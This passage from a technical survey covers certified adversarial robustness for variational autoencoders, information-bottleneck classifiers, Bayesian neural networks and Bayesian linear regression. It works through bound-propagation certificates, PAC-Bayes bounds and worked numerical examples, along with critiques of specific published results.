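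Ordinary training does not control the Jacobian everywhere. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) point out that the variational objective evaluates the encoder only at the training examples, so even a perfect optimum does not determine how the encoder behaves between them. They generate new images with the decoder and train the encoder to map them back to the codes that produced them. This improved robustness in tests on coloured digits and faces, but they say it provides no formal guarantee.

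Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, obtain one by restricting the networks themselves. They keep every weight matrix close to orthonormal, use activation functions with Lipschitz constant 1 and rescale the layers, which fixes the Lipschitz constants $a$ of the decoder and $b$ of the encoder mean before training. They compare reconstructions from separate code samples at $x$ and $x+\delta$. With fixed standard deviations $\sigma$, the mean squared distance between the codes is at most $b^2\|\delta\|^2+4\|\sigma\|^2$. Markov's inequality turns this into a probability, and the outputs stay within $r$ of each other with probability at least $\rho$ for all perturbations up to

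$$\frac1b\sqrt{(1-\rho)\frac{r^2}{a^2}-4\|\sigma\|^2}.$$

The paper also derives a second bound from the tail of a chi-squared distribution, and uses whichever bound is larger. For $r=8$, $\rho=0.5$, $\|\sigma\|=0.1$ and ten code dimensions, the radius guaranteed at every input is 0.22 if both Lipschitz constants are 5 and 0.05 if both are 10.

Here encoder noise reduces the guarantee, whereas in the formula of Camuto and colleagues it can increase it, because the two proofs make different assumptions about the decoder. Camuto and colleagues allow the decoder to be arbitrarily steep, so only noise can smooth it, while Barrett and colleagues limit its slope, so noise only spreads the reconstructions. Anyone who claims that high or low encoder variance indicates robustness therefore needs to specify whether the decoder's slope is limited.

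In experiments on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the guaranteed radius never exceeded the margin that Barrett and colleagues estimated by attacking the models, though it was often much smaller. Models with constrained Lipschitz constants also had larger estimated margins than ordinary autoencoders, and these constants affected robustness far more than $\|\sigma\|$ did. The useful range for the constants was roughly 5 to 10. Smaller constants damaged the reconstructions too much, and larger ones gave about the same robustness as an ordinary autoencoder.

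### The information bottleneck

The variational information bottleneck adds the same kind of noise to a classifier, and Alemi and colleagues reported that the resulting classifier was more resistant to adversarial inputs. The overlap argument makes this plausible, but the training objective penalises divergence between each code and a common prior, not between the codes of neighbouring inputs.

The distinction matters even under strong compression. Suppose the code is one-dimensional with variance 1, the prior is a standard normal, and each class's code distribution may diverge from the prior by up to 1 bit. The class means can then be $-1.18$ and $1.18$, and the two code distributions differ by 0.76 in total variation. A useful classifier needs a gap of this kind to transmit the label, and the objective does not prevent the mean from jumping from one value to the other between two very close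 inputs. A certificate would also need a limit on how far a perturbation can move the encoder's mean.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim again with stronger attacks. On MNIST, the bottleneck models again showed large gains under the single-step gradient sign attack, but some of their accuracies were too high to be credible. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image uniformly grey, which reduces any classifier to chance, or about 10 percent accuracy. The bottleneck models scored higher, so the attack was missing perturbations that would have fooled them.

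They then ran a 40-step attack with an L∞ limit of 0.2, restarting it from different random points. Accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts grew. Korshunova and colleagues attribute the earlier results to gradient obfuscation, where the shape of a model's loss surface keeps gradient-based attacks from finding nearby adversarial inputs.

On CIFAR-10, Korshunova and colleagues tested the conditional entropy bottleneck, a variant that fixes the variance of the code at 1. Under a standard 20-step attack, some ordinary, undefended networks beat the 45.8 percent accuracy reported for an adversarially trained network, another sign that the attack was too weak. A combination of stronger attacks reduced the ordinary networks' accuracy to zero. The bottleneck models' accuracy varied widely with the random seed and reached 15.8 percent at best. Some were significantly better than the undefended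 baseline, but Korshunova and colleagues could not explain the variation. They consider the evidence for a gain inconclusive and do not regard a bottleneck alone as a strong defence. They also note that Kuzina and colleagues later used other metrics to dispute the robustness that Camuto and colleagues had found in $\beta$-VAEs.

A toy problem helps distinguish compression from robustness. Each input has two features. The sign of the first, which ranges from −10 to 10, always gives the correct label, while the sign of the second, which ranges from −1 to 1, is correct 90 percent of the time. An optimal bottleneck needs only one bit about the first feature, and attacking that feature usually requires a large change. But the trained bottleneck also relied on the second feature, so an attacker could cause errors by shifting it by 1.

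## Certifying a trained Bayesian neural network

The guarantees from random weights apply only to posteriors of a particular shape, such as independent first-layer weights with equal standard deviations. A more general approach is to take a trained network, prove which weight settings make it safe for a whole set of inputs, and add up the posterior probability of those settings. The result depends on the full weight distribution, whereas a variance or an entropy at one input summarises only part of it.

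### Two kinds of robustness for a random network

Let $T$ be the set of inputs that an adversary can reach, usually all inputs within an L∞ distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and let $S$ be the set of acceptable outputs. Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define two properties. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network is safe on all of $T$:

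$$P_{\text{safe}}=\Pr_{w\sim q}\big(f(x',w)\in S\ \text{ for every } x'\in T\big).$$

Decision robustness holds if the decision based on the posterior predictive mean $\bar f(x')$ is acceptable for every $x'$ in $T$. If $S$ consists of the outputs within $\kappa$ of $\bar f(x)$, a certificate of decision robustness proves the conclusion of the stability claim for the single input $x$, without assuming anything about the uncertainty there. $S$ can also require that no class probability exceed a limit, in which case the certificate bounds the confidence from above.

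Either property can hold without the other. In the earlier example with 100 networks and 100 perturbations, every network misclassifies under one perturbation, so $P_{\text{safe}}=0$. But only one network fails under each perturbation, so the majority decision is robust. Conversely, suppose 95 percent of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.51 throughout $T$, and the other 5 percent give it 0 at one particular input. Then $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.95, but the average probability of the correct class at that input is 0.4845, so the decision is wrong.

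Probabilistic robustness can imply decision robustness if the definition of a safe network includes a margin. If a network counts as safe only when it gives the correct class a probability of at least $c$ throughout $T$, then $\bar f(x')\ge c\,P_{\text{safe}}$, because the unsafe networks contribute at least zero to the average. With $c=0.6$, a $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 5/6 guarantees the averaged decision, since the correct class then has an average probability above 1/2. Without such a guarantee, which property to certify depends on the deployed system. A device that draws one set of weights and keeps it needs probabilistic robustness, while one that averages many draws needs decision robustness.

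### Adding up boxes of safe weights

Wicker and colleagues compute a lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$ as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector from $q$ and put a box around it that extends a fixed number of standard deviations in every weight.
2. Calculate an interval that contains the outputs of all networks in the box at all inputs in $T$.
3. Keep the box if this interval lies inside $S$.
4. Add up the posterior probabilities of the boxes kept, with a correction if they overlap.

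Interval bound propagation carries out the second step, layer by layer. Each weight and each incoming activation has a lower and an upper limit, so the smallest and largest values of their product are among the four products of these limits. Adding the smallest products and the smallest bias gives a lower limit for the unit, and adding the largest gives an upper limit. Applying an increasing activation function, such as the ReLU, to these two limits then gives the limits on the unit's output.

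The last step is easy for a mean-field Gaussian. A box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ for weight $j$ has probability

$$P(R)=\prod_j\left[\Phi\Big(\frac{u_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\Big)-\Phi\Big(\frac{l_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\Big)\right].$$

A simple example is $f=wx$ with $w\sim N(1,0.3^2)$ and $x$ between 0.9 and 1.1, where an output is safe if it exceeds 0.5. For the weight box $[0.6,1.4]$, the four products of the endpoints of $w$ and $x$ are 0.54, 0.66, 1.26 and 1.54. The smallest exceeds 0.5, so the whole box is safe and contributes a probability of 0.818. The box $[1.4,1.9]$ is also safe and raises the total to 0.907.

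The exact value is 0.931, because a network is safe when $0.9w>0.5$, or $w>0.556$. Most of the probability that the algorithm misses comes from weights between 0.556 and 0.6. The algorithm discards the box $[0.5,0.6]$, which contains these weights, because the smallest output in the box is 0.45.

Boxes of provably unsafe weights give an upper bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$. In the box $[0.1,0.45]$ the largest output is 0.495, which is below 0.5, so every network in it fails and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is at most 0.968. Wicker and colleagues note that adversarial attacks can improve such bounds. A network is unsafe if it fails at a single input, so it is enough to check the most damaging one, here $x=0.9$. At that input, all outputs in the larger box $[0.1,0.55]$ are also below 0.5, which lowers the upper bound to 0.935.

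For decision robustness there is no need to sort the boxes into safe and unsafe. Each box $J_i$ contributes its worst output, weighted by its probability. If outputs lie between 0 and 1, weights outside all the boxes count as 0:

$$\bar f(x')\ \ge\ \sum_iP(J_i)\min_{x\in T,\,w\in J_i}f(x,w)\qquad\text{for every }x'\in T.$$

One box with 95 percent of the posterior and a worst output of 0.7 certifies an average of at least 0.665. If the same box held only 60 percent, the bound would be 0.42, too low to certify a majority. In regression, outputs have no lower limit, so the weights outside the boxes could make the average arbitrarily low. Under a Gaussian posterior, this formula therefore gives no finite bound.

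An HMC posterior is simpler to certify because it consists of a finite list of sampled networks. Each weight box shrinks to a single point, so only the inputs vary. The certificate then covers exactly the sampled networks, which may be what a user deploys, but not the posterior they were drawn from.

### Why large networks defeat fixed boxes

A weight lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. For 1,000 independent weights, the box that spans this range in every weight contains $0.9973^{1000}$, or about 7 percent, of the posterior probability. Even if the entire box is safe, it certifies only that 7 percent. Boxes of the same size centred elsewhere contain less probability, so certifying half the posterior takes at least eight boxes. With 10,000 weights, the minimum is about 280 billion.

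A box wide enough to hold half the probability needs to extend only 3.4 standard deviations per weight for 1,000 weights and 4.5 for 100,000, but interval propagation allows every weight in the box to take its worst value at once. If a unit adds up 100 inputs of value 1 and each weight has standard deviation $\sigma$, the sum has standard deviation $10\sigma$. A box of 4.5 standard deviations per weight lets the sum move by $450\sigma$, which is 45 of its own standard deviations. The certificate has to cover this combination of weights even though it practically never occurs.

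These calculations cast doubt on some of the published results. Wicker and colleagues examined 40 networks of about 5,000 weights each, trained to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They divided the input space into 1.8 million cells and reported that 74 percent were certifiably safe, with $P_{\text{safe}}$ above 0.98, and 21 percent were certifiably unsafe. The calculation took 61 hours, and each bound took about half a second. For an MNIST network with 128 hidden units, they reported an average lower bound above 0.5 on the probability of the correct digit up to $\varepsilon=0.075$. Each image took 25 seconds on one processor core.

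Both experiments used five boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations. Five such boxes contain less than $10^{-26}$ of the posterior probability for 5,000 independent weights, and less than $10^{-550}$ for the roughly 100,000 weights of the MNIST network. The lower bound on the average cannot exceed the probability contained in the boxes, so either the boxes were much wider than the paper states or the reported probabilities are wrong. The HMC results do not have this problem, because they involve no boxes in weight space.

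*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) reports an error of this kind in the code for an earlier, 2020 version of the method. The correct calculation multiplies the probabilities of all the weights within each box, then adds the results across boxes. The code instead combined the boxes for each weight separately, then multiplied across weights. For example, with two weights and two boxes, one box might cover the lower half of both distributions and the other the upper half of both. Each box has probability 0.25, so the correct total is 0.5. The code would return 1, because the boxes together cover each weight's whole distribution. That total includes networks with one weight from each box, which the algorithm never checked.

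### Linear bounds, larger boxes and splitting

Intervals lose information about how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a network computes $wx-0.5x$, where $w$ is in $[0.6,1.4]$ and $x$ is in $[0.9,1.1]$, and an output is safe if it is positive. Interval propagation takes the smallest $wx$, 0.54, and subtracts the largest $0.5x$, 0.55. This gives a lower limit of $-0.01$, which is too low to certify the box, even though the two extremes can't occur together because they require different values of $x$.

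Linear bound propagation replaces the intervals with linear functions of the inputs and weights. If $w\ge w_L$ and $x\ge x_L$, the product of $w-w_L$ and $x-x_L$ cannot be negative, and so

$$wx\ \ge\ w_Lx+x_Lw-w_Lx_L.$$

In this example, the linear lower bound is $0.6x+0.9w-0.54$. Subtracting $0.5x$ leaves $0.1x+0.9w-0.54$, whose smallest value is 0.09. This is also the true minimum, so the box passes. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers for linear propagation, and in proportion to the number of layers for interval propagation.

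Batten and colleagues keep linear propagation but change the boxes of weights. Their first method starts with a small box and enlarges it until the safety proof fails, so the size adapts to each image. With the same sampled weights, the result can never be worse than with a fixed box of the initial size. Their second method also uses the gradient of the safety margin with respect to the weights. If increasing a weight raises the margin, the box extends further above that weight's sampled value than below it. Weights that feed an inactive ReLU do not affect the output locally, so the box can extend further in both directions for those weights. Computing the gradients added at most 3.3 percent to the running time.

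They compared both methods with the corrected fixed-box algorithm and allowed every method the same number of safety proofs per image. They also searched for the best fixed box size. The table gives the average certified lower bound on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

| Network | Input radius | Fixed boxes | Expanding boxes | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 128 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
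| MNIST, 1 hidden layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

The gains are large for networks with one hidden layer, but no method certified anything for the largest MNIST network, even when each pixel could change by only a thousandth of its range. The CIFAR-10 result uses a radius of zero, so it bounds the probability that a sampled network classifies the unperturbed image correctly and does not concern input robustness. Only the last three layers of that network have random weights.

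Most of the MNIST networks also had narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001, which makes wide boxes easier to certify. The network with two layers of 50 units had standard deviations of about 0.001.

Branch and bound improves the result by splitting boxes that fail. In the one-weight example, the discarded box $[0.5,0.6]$ contains the safe piece $[0.575,0.6]$, whose smallest output is 0.5175. Adding this piece raises the certified probability from 0.907 to 0.920, and further splits approach the boundary at 0.556. Wicker and colleagues mention this refinement but warn that it sharply increases running time. Splitting each of 1,000 weights once would produce $2^{1000}$ boxes, so a practical method must split only the few weights that matter most.

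### Averaging one layer at a time

If the deployed predictor is an average over weights, it does not need protection against the worst weights in a box. In the one-weight example, the average output is exactly $x$, so it ranges from 0.9 to 1.1. Using the worst weights within three standard deviations would instead give limits of 0.09 and 2.09.

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, avoid this pessimism with dynamic programming, a technique that breaks a calculation into steps and solves them from last to first. Let $V_k(z)$ be the average final prediction when the activations entering layer $k$ are $z$. Leaving out biases, with $\phi$ as the activation function and $h$ as the function that turns the final scores into a prediction,

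$$V_K(z)=\mathbb{E}_{W_K}[h(W_Kz)],\qquad V_{k-1}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\big[V_k(\phi(W_{k-1}z))\big].$$

If the weights of different layers are independent, $V_0(x)$ equals the posterior predictive mean $\bar f(x)$. Each step averages over only one layer's weights, because $V_k$ already includes the later layers.

The functions $V_k$ are too complicated to compute exactly, so Adams and colleagues enclose each one between piecewise linear functions. The average of a linear function depends only on the mean activation. For a ReLU, the mean activation is given by the Gaussian formula that Wu and colleagues used to propagate moments. Here the formula gives provable bounds because the mean is convex in the layer's input: any tangent plane lies below it, and a suitable plane through the corners of a region lies above it. Far from the centre, the proof uses a separate bound on the Gaussian tails,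 so the result covers the entire posterior, not only the weights inside some boxes.

The BNN-DP paper compares its method with an earlier one by Berrada and colleagues, which cuts off each weight's distribution at three or five standard deviations. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, cutting off at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1 percent of the posterior probability. The earlier method therefore solves an easier problem, and its bounds do not certify the full network.

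Even so, BNN-DP certified larger radii than the earlier method. For MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 64 to 512 units, its average L∞ radii were 0.013 to 0.015, compared with 0.007 to 0.009 for the earlier method cut off at five standard deviations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the BNN-DP radii are roughly 3 to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. With three hidden layers of 64 units, the certified radius on MNIST fell to 0.0032, compared with 0.0014 for the earlier method. BNN-DP was also about a thousand times faster on FashionMNIST.

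The difference was greater in a regression task on a robot arm. With two hidden layers of 256 units and input changes of up to 0.001, the upper and lower bounds on the mean prediction were 0.97 apart with BNN-DP and 9,421 apart with the earlier method. With a third hidden layer, the BNN-DP gap was 69, even though the allowed input change was halved. Dividing the activations into more regions tightens the bounds but can take time exponential in the number of units, although two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments.

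The certified radii for convolutional networks were tiny. On CIFAR-10, BNN-DP certified radii of at most 0.00011, less than 3 percent of one brightness step. The earlier method reported radii up to 0.00021, but only for the truncated posterior, and it took about 200 to 250 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for BNN-DP.

BNN-DP cannot be used to assess probabilistic robustness, because averaging discards the information about which individual networks fail. Its certificate covers the exact average over $q$, but Adams and colleagues note that the method can also handle the average of finitely many draws by bounding a weighted sum of ordinary networks.

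### Estimating robustness from sampled networks

Much of this difficulty disappears if a small probability of error is acceptable. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) draw one set of weights at a time and check the resulting ordinary network with an existing verifier. The weights are fixed during each check, so only the inputs vary. The proportion of networks that pass is an estimate of $P_{\text{safe}}$.

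The sample size follows from the Chernoff bound. For an error of at most $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$, it is enough to take

$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\log\frac2\gamma.$$

With $\theta=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.01$, this gives the same 1,060 draws as the earlier calculation for a sample average. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

Cardelli and colleagues reduce the required sample size further with a bound that is tighter when the probability is near 0 or 1. Their procedure updates a confidence interval after every draw and stops once the sample is large enough for the values in that interval. If no sampled network fails, about 210 draws are enough for the same accuracy when a tenth of the permitted error probability is allotted to the confidence interval. A smaller sample saves computation because every draw requires a separate verification.

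The problem has two versions. In the first, a network fails if an allowed input changes its class probabilities by more than a chosen amount. This version depends only on the uncertainty in the weights. In the second, the method also draws the predicted class at random from the class probabilities. A network that gives two classes equal probability then tends to fail even if those probabilities never change, so this version includes aleatoric uncertainty. Readers can therefore compare the two results only if they know which version produced each one.

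As with randomised smoothing, the result holds only with a stated confidence, whereas the box method's bounds are certain. The estimate also has an additive error, so 1,060 successful checks cannot establish a failure probability as low as one in a million. For a network with thousands of weights, however, an estimate with 99 percent confidence is usually more useful than a guaranteed lower bound of $10^{-26}$ on $P_{\text{safe}}$.

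The same procedure applies to any posterior from which one can draw weights. Cardelli and colleagues used it to compare HMC, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and traffic signs, and they recommend probabilistic robustness as a criterion for choosing between models. Comparing certified lower bounds is less reliable, because a higher bound can come from a tighter proof as well as from a more robust posterior. For example, either could explain why Wicker and colleagues certified higher lower bounds for HMC than for variational inference on the collision-avoidance task.

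### Training for a certificate

A certificate fails if the network is fragile or if the bounds are too loose, and training can address both. Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, change the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that rewards weights for fitting the data. In its simplest form, their robust likelihood mixes the probability of the correct label at the training input with its lowest value nearby:

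$$p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,w)=\lambda\,p(y\mid x,w)+(1-\lambda)\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}p(y\mid x+\delta,w).$$

Computing the exact minimum is too hard for a large network, so training uses a lower bound from interval propagation. Each evaluation uses fixed weights, which avoids the boxes in weight space. The method works with HMC and several kinds of variational inference.

Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 at $x$ and 0.40 at the worst nearby input, and another gives it 0.85 and 0.75. The ordinary likelihood is higher for the first network. With $\lambda=0.5$, the robust likelihoods are 0.675 and 0.80, so the posterior moves towards weights like those of the second.

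With this training, Wicker and colleagues certified accuracies of up to 75 percent on MNIST and 73 percent on FashionMNIST for $\varepsilon=0.1$, and up to 50 percent on CIFAR-10 for $\varepsilon=1/255$. The largest certified radius was twice that of networks trained with the ordinary likelihood. These figures are for a predictor that averages a finite number of sampled networks, so the problem of box probabilities does not arise.

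Robust training can greatly reduce accuracy. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues trained a network to distinguish two kinds of traffic sign. With ordinary training it reached 98 percent accuracy, but they could not certify any images. With robust training they reported certificates for 54 percent of 250 test images at $\varepsilon=2/255$, but accuracy fell to 72 percent. The certified share again relies on boxes too small to hold much of the posterior over the network's 471,000 weights, though the loss of accuracy does not depend on that calculation.

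The 2021 paper also reports, from a qualitative comparison, that robust training gives better calibrated uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data. Strictly, calibration means that predictions with 80 percent confidence are correct 80 percent of the time. One cannot check this on an image that belongs to none of the classes, so the observation is better described as lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

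The changed likelihood also affects what the posterior means. For the first network in the example, the robust likelihood is 0.675 for the correct label and at most 0.05 for the other. These add up to at most 0.725, because the formula takes a separate worst case for each label, so the robust likelihood is not a probability distribution over labels, although the paper treats it as one. It is safer to regard the posterior as a distribution over weights that fit the data and resist perturbation. Disagreement between networks drawn from it measures uncertainty among networks of that kind, so its epistemic uncertainty is not directly comparable with that of an ordinary posterior.

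### How certificates relate to the reported uncertainty

Two models can have the same predictive uncertainty at an input but opposite certificates. The linear model discussed earlier had a variance of 0.01 at $x=(1,0)$ whether its slope was 2 or 20. Suppose an adversary can change the first feature by up to 0.1, and a network is safe if its output stays within 1 of the mean prediction at $x$. With slope 2, nearly every sampled network is safe, and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is practically 1. With slope 20, the adversary can move each output by about 2 in either direction, so no network is safe and $P_{\text{safe}}$ is 0. The certificates differ because they depend on the means of the weights, which do not affect the variance at $x$.

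The width of the posterior still matters, but its effect depends on whether the network at its centre is safe. In the one-weight example, where networks with $w>0.556$ are safe, reducing the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1 raises $P_{\text{safe}}$ from 0.931 to 0.999995 when the mean weight is 1, but lowers it from 0.43 to 0.29 when the mean weight is 0.5.

Batten and colleagues tested the extreme case of very narrow posteriors. For their MNIST network with one hidden layer of 256 units, 89 percent of correctly classified images had a certified bound either above 99.9 percent or below 0.1 percent. Networks drawn from such a posterior are almost identical, so they tend to be all safe or all unsafe, and their agreement at $x$ does not indicate which.

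## Bounding average error under perturbation

A certificate for a trained network covers one input at a time, whereas PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds limit how often networks drawn from $q$ make mistakes on new inputs, including perturbed ones. These bounds use the KL divergence from $q$ to the prior, which variational training already computes, so they seem to offer a ready-made link between a posterior and robustness.

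### How the bound works

Let $\ell(w,(x,y))$ be a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. Write $R(w)$ for its average over the data distribution and $\hat R(w)$ for its average over $n$ training examples. If the prior $p$ does not depend on these examples, then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the training sample, every $q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)]\le\mathbb{E}_q[\hat R(w)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\gamma}}{2n}}.$$

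The proof starts with weights $w$ fixed before anyone sees the data. For such weights, $\hat R(w)$ averages $n$ independent losses and is usually close to $R(w)$. Let $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measure the gap between them. Over random training samples, the mean of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)}$ is at most $n+1$. By Markov's inequality, the average of this exponential over the prior is therefore below $(n+1)/\gamma$ with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

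Moving from the prior to $q$ takes a general inequality, which holds for any function $\phi$ of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\phi]\le\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\ln\mathbb{E}_p[e^\phi].$$

Setting $\phi=n\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)$ and using the convexity of kl gives

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_q[\hat R]\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_q[R]\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\gamma}}{n}.$$

The square-root version follows because $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)\ge2(a-b)^2$. The KL term is the price of choosing $q$ after looking at the data.

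To cover an adversary, replace the loss by its worst value in the $\varepsilon$-ball:

$$\ell_\varepsilon(w,(x,y))=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(w,(x+\delta,y)).$$

The proof still works. For fixed weights, $\ell_\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on a single example, so its values on the training set are still independent.

Suppose $n=60{,}000$, the KL divergence is 5,000, $\gamma=0.05$ and the measured worst-case training error is 0.10. The logarithm is about 14, so the added term is $\sqrt{5{,}014/120{,}000}\approx0.204$ and the bound is about 0.30. The kl version of the bound gives 0.26.

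A divergence of 5,000 is modest for a neural network. With 100,000 weights, it is 0.05 per weight, equivalent to moving each mean by about a third of the prior's standard deviation without changing any widths. Some of the MNIST posteriors that Batten and colleagues certified had standard deviations of about 0.00001. If the prior's standard deviation were 0.1, the narrower widths alone would add $\ln(10{,}000)-\frac12\approx8.7$ per weight to the divergence, and the bound would exceed 1.

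An attack can miss damaging perturbations, so the training error of 0.10 is only a lower limit on the worst-case training error. If the true value were 0.25, the bound would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. A verifier that gives an upper limit on the training error avoids this problem. Without one, the bound of 0.30 still limits the error that the same attack will cause on new images, provided that the attack uses only the sampled weights and the example, but a better attack may cause more.

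### What changes for an averaged predictor

The bound covers the case where a new network is drawn for each query and the attacker sees which one. A majority vote over networks can be wrong at $x+\delta$ only if at least half the posterior probability is on networks that are wrong there. The vote's worst-case error is therefore at most twice the bound, or 0.61 in the example.

Averaging the networks' probabilities instead of their votes requires a different loss, because the averaged prediction can be wrong even when only 5 percent of the networks are wrong, as in an earlier example. The factor of two holds for the loss $1-p(y\mid x,w)$, because the average loss over the networks is at least one half whenever the averaged prediction is wrong.

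Doubling can also give a bound that is far too loose. In the earlier example with 100 networks and 100 perturbations, the worst-case error of a sampled network is 1, but the vote is never wrong.

### Averaging over perturbations

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) replaces the worst perturbation with random ones, drawn from a distribution that may differ between examples. It defines the averaged risk as the probability that one such perturbation makes the majority vote misclassify an example, and the averaged-max risk as the probability that at least one of several draws does.

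Neither risk can exceed the worst-case risk, so an upper bound on either one does not bound the error under an optimal attack. Viallard and colleagues also prove that the worst-case risk exceeds the averaged risk by at most the total variation distance between randomly perturbed and worst-case perturbed examples. This distance depends on the unknown worst perturbations and can be as large as 1. In the earlier linear MNIST model, where Gaussian noise almost never flips the label but a shorter adversarial perturbation always can, the averaged risk is practically 0, the worst-case risk is 1 and the distance is practically 1.

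The bound for the averaged risk has the same form as before, where $n$ is the number of original examples. Perturbed copies of the same image do not increase $n$ because they are not independent. For the averaged-max risk, one version of the bound adds a term that grows when different voters have different worst perturbations.

Viallard and colleagues used differentiable decision trees as voters in their experiments, not neural networks. For each task, they trained the trees and the prior on about 7,000 images and fit the posterior on another 5,000. Learning the prior from separate data keeps the KL term small without invalidating the bound. They attacked the prior's vote with projected gradient descent and added a little uniform noise, so that the perturbations would be independent of the posterior. The table shows their results for telling 1s from 7s in MNIST, with L2 perturbations of length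 about 1. The last column comes from an ordinary projected gradient attack.

| Perturbation used in training | Averaged risk | Bound on it | Error under ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| uniform noise | 15.1% | 35.5% | 15.1% |
| gradient attack plus noise | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |

These bounds are informative, and the measured attack errors stayed below them, though the theorem does not guarantee this. For the trees trained on uniform noise, a different iterative attack caused an error of 6.3 percent, twice the corresponding averaged risk of 3.1 percent. The bounds for the averaged-max risk were looser. With the best training method they were about 14 percent, and the version with the disagreement term rose to 139 percent when the trees could output any value between −1 and 1 instead of a definite vote.

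### Regression with an adversarially robust posterior

Squared error has no upper limit, so regression needs a different proof. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, study the model $y=w\cdot x$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. An adversary with an L2 limit of $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by moving the input along $w$, in the direction that enlarges the existing error. The worst-case negative log-likelihood is therefore

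$$\ell_\varepsilon(w,(x,y))=\tfrac12\ln(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The robust posterior is proportional to $p(w)\exp(-\sum_i\ell_\varepsilon(w,(x_i,y_i)))$. The loss $\ell_\varepsilon$ depends directly on the slope, unlike the posterior variance in the earlier linear model. If the error before the attack is 0.5 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the squared error under attack is 0.49 for a slope of 2 and 6.25 for a slope of 20.

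The paper bounds the ordinary and the adversarial loss for both the ordinary and the robust posterior, which makes four cases. The proofs assume that a true linear model with parameter $w^*$ generated the labels, and they limit the prior variance $\tau^2$. For the robust posterior under the attack radius it was trained for, the condition is

$$\tau^2<\frac{\sigma^2}{2\big(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2+\varepsilon^2\big)}.$$

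One term of the bound does not shrink as the data set grows. For $d$ features it is $s^2/(2(1-c))$, with

$$c=\frac{2\tau^2(\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2+\varepsilon^2)}{\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=2\left(c(d-1)+1+\frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\|w^*\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Sabanayagam and colleagues used $d=5$, $\sigma^2=1/9$, $\tau^2=0.01$ and $\|w^*\|^2=0.5$ in their synthetic test. If $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the constant term alone is about 7.6, whereas the true parameter has an average adversarial loss of about 0.5. Computing the term also requires $\|w^*\|$, which a user with real data does not know.

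On seven real data sets, the robust posterior had a lower average loss than the ordinary one under attacks with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The improvement ranged from 0.002 to 0.036 and was sometimes smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs. On clean data, the robust posterior had a slightly higher loss in five of the seven sets.

The adversarial certificates do not cover these experiments. The features were standardised and the prior variance was $1/d$, so the certificates require $\sigma^2>2$. With that much assumed noise, the loss cannot fall below 1.27, but all seven reported clean losses are lower. The evidence for the robust posterior on real data is therefore empirical.

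### Treating the adversary as a random channel

A worst-case loss assumes that the adversary always finds the most damaging perturbation. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) instead treats the attack as uncertain and models the adversary as a channel $p(x'\mid x,w)$, a probability distribution over the corrupted input $x'$ that the model receives in place of $x$.

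Their proactive defence puts the channel into training. The probability of a label becomes an average over possible attacks:

$$p_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x,w)=\int p(y\mid x',w)\,p(x'\mid x,w)\,dx'.$$

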